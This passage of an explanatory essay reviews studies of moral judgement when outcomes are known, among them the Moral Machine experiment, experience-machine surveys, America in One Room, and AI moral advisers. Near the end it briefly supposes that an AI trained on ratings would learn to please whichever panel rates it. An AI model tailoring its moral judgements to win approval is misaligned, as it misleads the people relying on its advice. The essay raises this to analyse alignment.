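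Another plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is to train several AI systems to reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuitions or to simple theories. Nobody would have to grade philosophy, because developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics, physics and forecasting, and then put the moral questions to those that did best. This would help if the same habits of thought lead to the truth on both kinds of question. However, Bentham's Bulldog accepts that good reasoning may not be enough in ethics if a system starts from the wrong intuitions, and accurate forecasts wouldn't show whether it had.

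## Studies of how people and AI judge outcomes they know

Researchers can test whether a change is easier to judge once its effects are known by telling people exactly what each option leads to and seeing whether they agree. If they still disagree, even a perfect forecast would not resolve their disagreement.

### The Moral Machine

The largest study of this kind is about self-driving cars. For *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) built a website where visitors choose what a car with failed brakes should do. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

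Visitors were told who would die and what kind of people they were, so they had nothing to forecast. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the victims' age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. People most strongly preferred to save humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to save young characters than old ones, which means they saved the young in about three out of four choices between a young group and an old one.

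Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries by these preferences and found three clusters. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in an Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Saudi Arabia, than in a Western one. It was stronger in a Southern cluster, mostly Latin American countries and places with French influence. The Southern countries also cared less about saving humans over pets, and more about saving women and fit people.

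Most of these differences are in the strength of a preference, not its direction. For example, people in nearly all countries preferred to save women. Among the 492,921 visitors who answered questions about themselves, no split by sex, age, income, education, politics or religion produced two groups with opposite preferences on any of the nine factors. The clustering method can also make countries look further apart than they are. It puts all nine factors on a common scale, so a factor on which countries barely differ counts as much as one on which they differ a lot.

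But differences in strength matter when two preferences conflict. Suppose people in country A give 5 points to saving a child over an old person and 3 points to saving someone crossing legally over a jaywalker, while people in country B give 3 and 4. Both groups favour the young and the law-abiding, but if a child is jaywalking and an old person is crossing legally, people in A would save the child and people in B would save the old person. Changes in values often involve similar trade-offs.

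People's surroundings may also affect how they judge an outcome. People in countries with more unequal incomes tended to favour high-status characters more strongly, with a correlation of 0.41. Awad and colleagues suggest that living with inequality may influence people's moral preferences, or that egalitarian norms may reduce both inequality and the preference for high-status people. If the first explanation is right, people who knew everything about a future society could still judge it by standards they picked up from the present one.

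The visitors were volunteers, so they may not represent their countries. They also judged single accidents, without knowing what it would be like to live among cars programmed this way.

### The missing third option

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that visitors could not say that the car should ignore a person's age or sex. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain similar questions, and gave about half of them the option to treat both groups equally. Of those who had to pick a side, 87.7% chose to save women over men, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

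Forced choices can therefore exaggerate disagreement. The 12.3% who chose to save men seemed to disagree with everyone else, but most people on both sides probably didn't want the car to consider sex. Bigman and Gray sampled only two Western countries, so they did not test whether a third option would also reduce the differences between clusters of countries.

In their *Reply*, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. Bigman and Gray had run a second study in which the third option also mentioned killing, and support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 points lower on half of the questions. In that study, 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore people's sex, but 53.1% now wanted it to save people who obeyed the law over people who didn't.

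The reply also reports on 585,531 visitors to the Moral Machine who could set a slider for each factor, whose midpoint meant equal treatment. The midpoint was the most common choice for sex and fitness, but not for age, where most people favoured the young. In Bigman and Gray's first study, about 80% wanted the car to treat children and old people equally. The sliders may have understated support for equality, because each one's starting position was estimated from the visitor's earlier forced choices. Still, the results on age were opposite, although the outcomes were equally clear to people under both methods.

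People who agree on equal treatment may still disagree about what a self-driving car should do. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) consider a car that is heading for a woman and can avoid her only by hitting a man. It could choose at random, or it could stay on course and kill the woman. Both rules ignore sex, but only the first gives the two people an equal chance. Staying on course was the most popular rule in their study. Legislators could similarly agree that a new technology must respect privacy but disagree about whether that means banning it.

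### Judging a life from inside and outside

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank, believing that everything was real. He expected most people to refuse to plug in. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of 79 students (84%) chose reality when asked.

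The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question. He told students that they had been in a machine all their lives and asked whether they wanted to leave. He told some nothing about their real lives, some that they were really prisoners, and others that they were really millionaires. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports the results, shown here with those from Weijers.

| What people were told | Chose reality | Chose the machine |
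|---|---|---|
| They live in reality and can enter a machine | 84% | 16% |
| They live in a machine, with no details of their real life | 54% | 46% |
| They live in a machine and are really a millionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |
| They live in a machine and are really in a maximum-security prison | 13% | 87% |

If a society voted on such a machine and people answered like these students, 16% would support it beforehand, and about half would vote to stay once everyone was inside. Neither vote would depend on a mistake about what the machine does. Someone who waited for the effects to become clear before judging would have more information, but would also be judging from inside the new life.

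The size of the gap is uncertain. De Brigard had only 24 students in each group, so the difference between 54% and 50% is a single student. He also didn't ask his students Nozick's original question, so part of the gap may come from differences between his students and the students who were asked it.

Weijers tried to remove any bias towards the status quo. In his final version, students advised a stranger who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and 55% recommended the machine. Weijers (2019) breaks down the rise from 16% to 55% in *There's No Place Like Home*, the slides for a later talk. About 16 points came from removing irrelevant details, 12 from asking about a stranger, and 12 from dividing the stranger's past between the two lives. On these figures, status quo bias explains less than a third of the rise, though making the changes in a different order might have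 given a different split.

Some people also didn't accept the facts they were given. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 34% of those who rejected Nozick's machine in Weijers's test appeared to ignore part of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. People who are told what a real technology will do may likewise judge the effects they expect instead of those in the forecast. Expertise may not help much, since the encyclopedia describes another study in which philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the question.

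In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) told 81 people that the stranger would be equally happy in the experience machine or in reality, and 73 chose reality. Most people therefore seem to value reality for its own sake, but many would give it up for enough pleasure. The encyclopedia criticises Rowland for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. Bigman and Gray make the same complaint about the Moral Machine. This probably matters less in Rowland's study, because he asked people to explain their choices and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference.

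Preferring the life one already has may not be a bias. Basil Smith, another critic of these experiments, argued that people reasonably want to keep the particular people and places they love. Weijers later tested this idea on American adults. Of the 140 he offered a machine, 42% said that accepting would be best for them. That figure rose to 68% among another 101 who were told that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own. Such attachments could be a good answer to the reversal test, since they give people a reason to resist a change in either direction.

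If attachment is the explanation, people could reasonably reject a technology before they use it and refuse to give it up afterwards. Their judgement could also change as the technology spreads, even if its effects on each user stay the same. Someone who would not enter a machine while their friends were outside might do so once most of them had.

### Information and discussion

In September 2019, 523 Americans went to Dallas for an experiment called America in One Room, which Bzdek (2026) describes in *Can deliberation save democracy?*. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in moderated small groups, read balanced briefings, and questioned experts with competing views. This was a deliberative poll, a method that James Fishkin of Stanford University uses to find out what people would think if they had time to learn about an issue and discuss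 it.

Participants answered the same questions before and after the weekend. Democrats and Republicans were extremely polarised on 26 of 49 policy proposals. Fishkin and his colleague Larry Diamond reported that the two parties moved closer on 22 of the 26, and that 19 of these changes were statistically significant. The organisers say in the online magazine Persuasion that all 26 showed significant depolarisation, especially among people who started with the most extreme views. The two counts may come from different comparisons, such as one between whole parties and one between people at the extremes.

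A control group answered the same questions without attending, so national events that affected everyone are unlikely to explain the change. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports large changes in policy attitudes and large falls in hostility between the parties. But the parties can move closer and still disagree. If support for a proposal falls from 80% to 70% in one party and rises from 20% to 30% in the other, the gap shrinks by a third, but the majorities are still on opposite sides.

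Accounts differ on whether the effects lasted. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) says that participants' views became more moderate in the short run and that they were more likely to take part in civil society in the long run. One of its discussion questions assumes that they "ultimately went back to their old views". The organisers say in Persuasion that, compared with the control group, participants voted overwhelmingly in line with their post-discussion views in the 2020 presidential election, over a year later. Both accounts could be right, because someone could return to most of their old views and still vote on the basis of one that had changed.

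The experiment does not show that people agree once they know a policy's effects, because the experts whom participants questioned disagreed. It also changed several things at once. Besides receiving briefings, conservative professionals talked with homeless people, and people on low incomes talked with corporate executives. Participants who changed their minds about a proposal might have learned what it would do or come to care more about the people it would affect. Researchers could partly separate these explanations by giving a randomly chosen group only the briefings. If that group's views changed as much as those of the people who met, information would probably be the main cause.

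### The dispute over social media

The dispute over social media and adolescents also mixes facts with values. Researchers disagree about how much social media harms teenagers' mental health, and people who accept the same estimate can still disagree about whether governments should restrict it. In this invented example, three people consider a social media ban for under-16s.

| | Cases of depression she or he expects the ban to prevent, per 1,000 teenagers | Fewest cases that would justify the ban | Supports the ban? |
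|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30 | 20 | Yes |
| Ben | 10 | 20 | No |
| Carla | 30 | 50 | No |

Anna and Ben disagree only about how many cases the ban would prevent. If a good trial showed that it would prevent 30, Ben would change his mind. The trial wouldn't change Carla's mind, because she already expects 30 and gives more weight to what teenagers would lose.

A survey of experts would group Ben with Carla if it covered only support for a ban, and Anna with Carla if it covered only depression. To tell the two kinds of disagreement apart, researchers have to ask what effect each expert expects and how large it would need to be to justify the policy. Even then, Carla's higher threshold may come from another factual belief, such as that the ban would isolate lonely teenagers, rather than from her values. Researchers would have to ask about each important effect before treating the remaining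 disagreement as one about values.

The answers also depend on what everyone else does. A girl whose friends all use an app may not want to give it up alone, but may be happy for everyone to leave together. A government that knew how the app affects her would still not know which of these preferences to follow.

Parents and teenagers could also accept the same figures for depression and still disagree, if growing up with social media has made the teenagers value constant contact more.

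### AI as a judge

An AI system could learn to judge known outcomes by copying a human expert. *MedEthEx*, an early system described in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, learned from one medical ethicist. The ethicist considered cases such as a patient refusing treatment. For each possible response, she rated how strongly four duties applied: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. She then said which response was right. The system looked for a rule that explained all her answers and used it to predict her answers in new cases.

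Such predictions are easy to score, but the score measures only how well the system imitates its trainer. MedEthEx needs one answer to each training case, so it can't learn from two ethicists who disagree. If two ethicists give opposite answers to 20% of yes-or-no questions, any system has to contradict one of them on each of those questions, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 90%.

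Researchers can also ask readers whether the AI's judgements are good. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked a representative sample of 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, without telling them which were which. This kept readers from marking an answer down just because they knew a machine wrote it.

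Judges can still reward good writing, even though it doesn't make a recommendation any better. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* notes that sophisticated language may affect how intelligent people think a model is. It also cites evidence from health care that people are more willing to follow an artificial adviser's ethical recommendations if it seems intelligent, and that its voice can help it seem so.

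Researchers could test how much the writing affects readers' ratings by having an AI system argue equally well for opposite answers to the same moral question. If two groups of readers each read a different essay and both gave it 8 out of 10, the ratings would mostly reflect the quality of the argument, because the two answers can't both be right.

Readers may also share a mistake. In 1950, a panel of typical Americans might have rated a well-written defence of the stigma against children born outside marriage above an equally good essay against it. A panel today would probably do the reverse. An AI system trained to earn high ratings would learn to please whichever panel rated it, so we couldn't use the ratings it earned to decide which panel to trust.

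Researchers can check whether an AI system's answers are consistent without relying on readers' approval. They could ask it about the experience machine, once as someone already inside and once as someone outside, keeping the happiness and relationships in each life the same. They could also give it the Moral Machine's dilemmas with and without a third option. If its answers depended on which life came first or on whether an option contained the word "kill", it would have the same weaknesses as the human participants. Passing these tests would show that it was more reliable than they were in one respect. But it wouldn't show which choice is better, because a system that always chose the machine would be as consistent as one that always chose reality.
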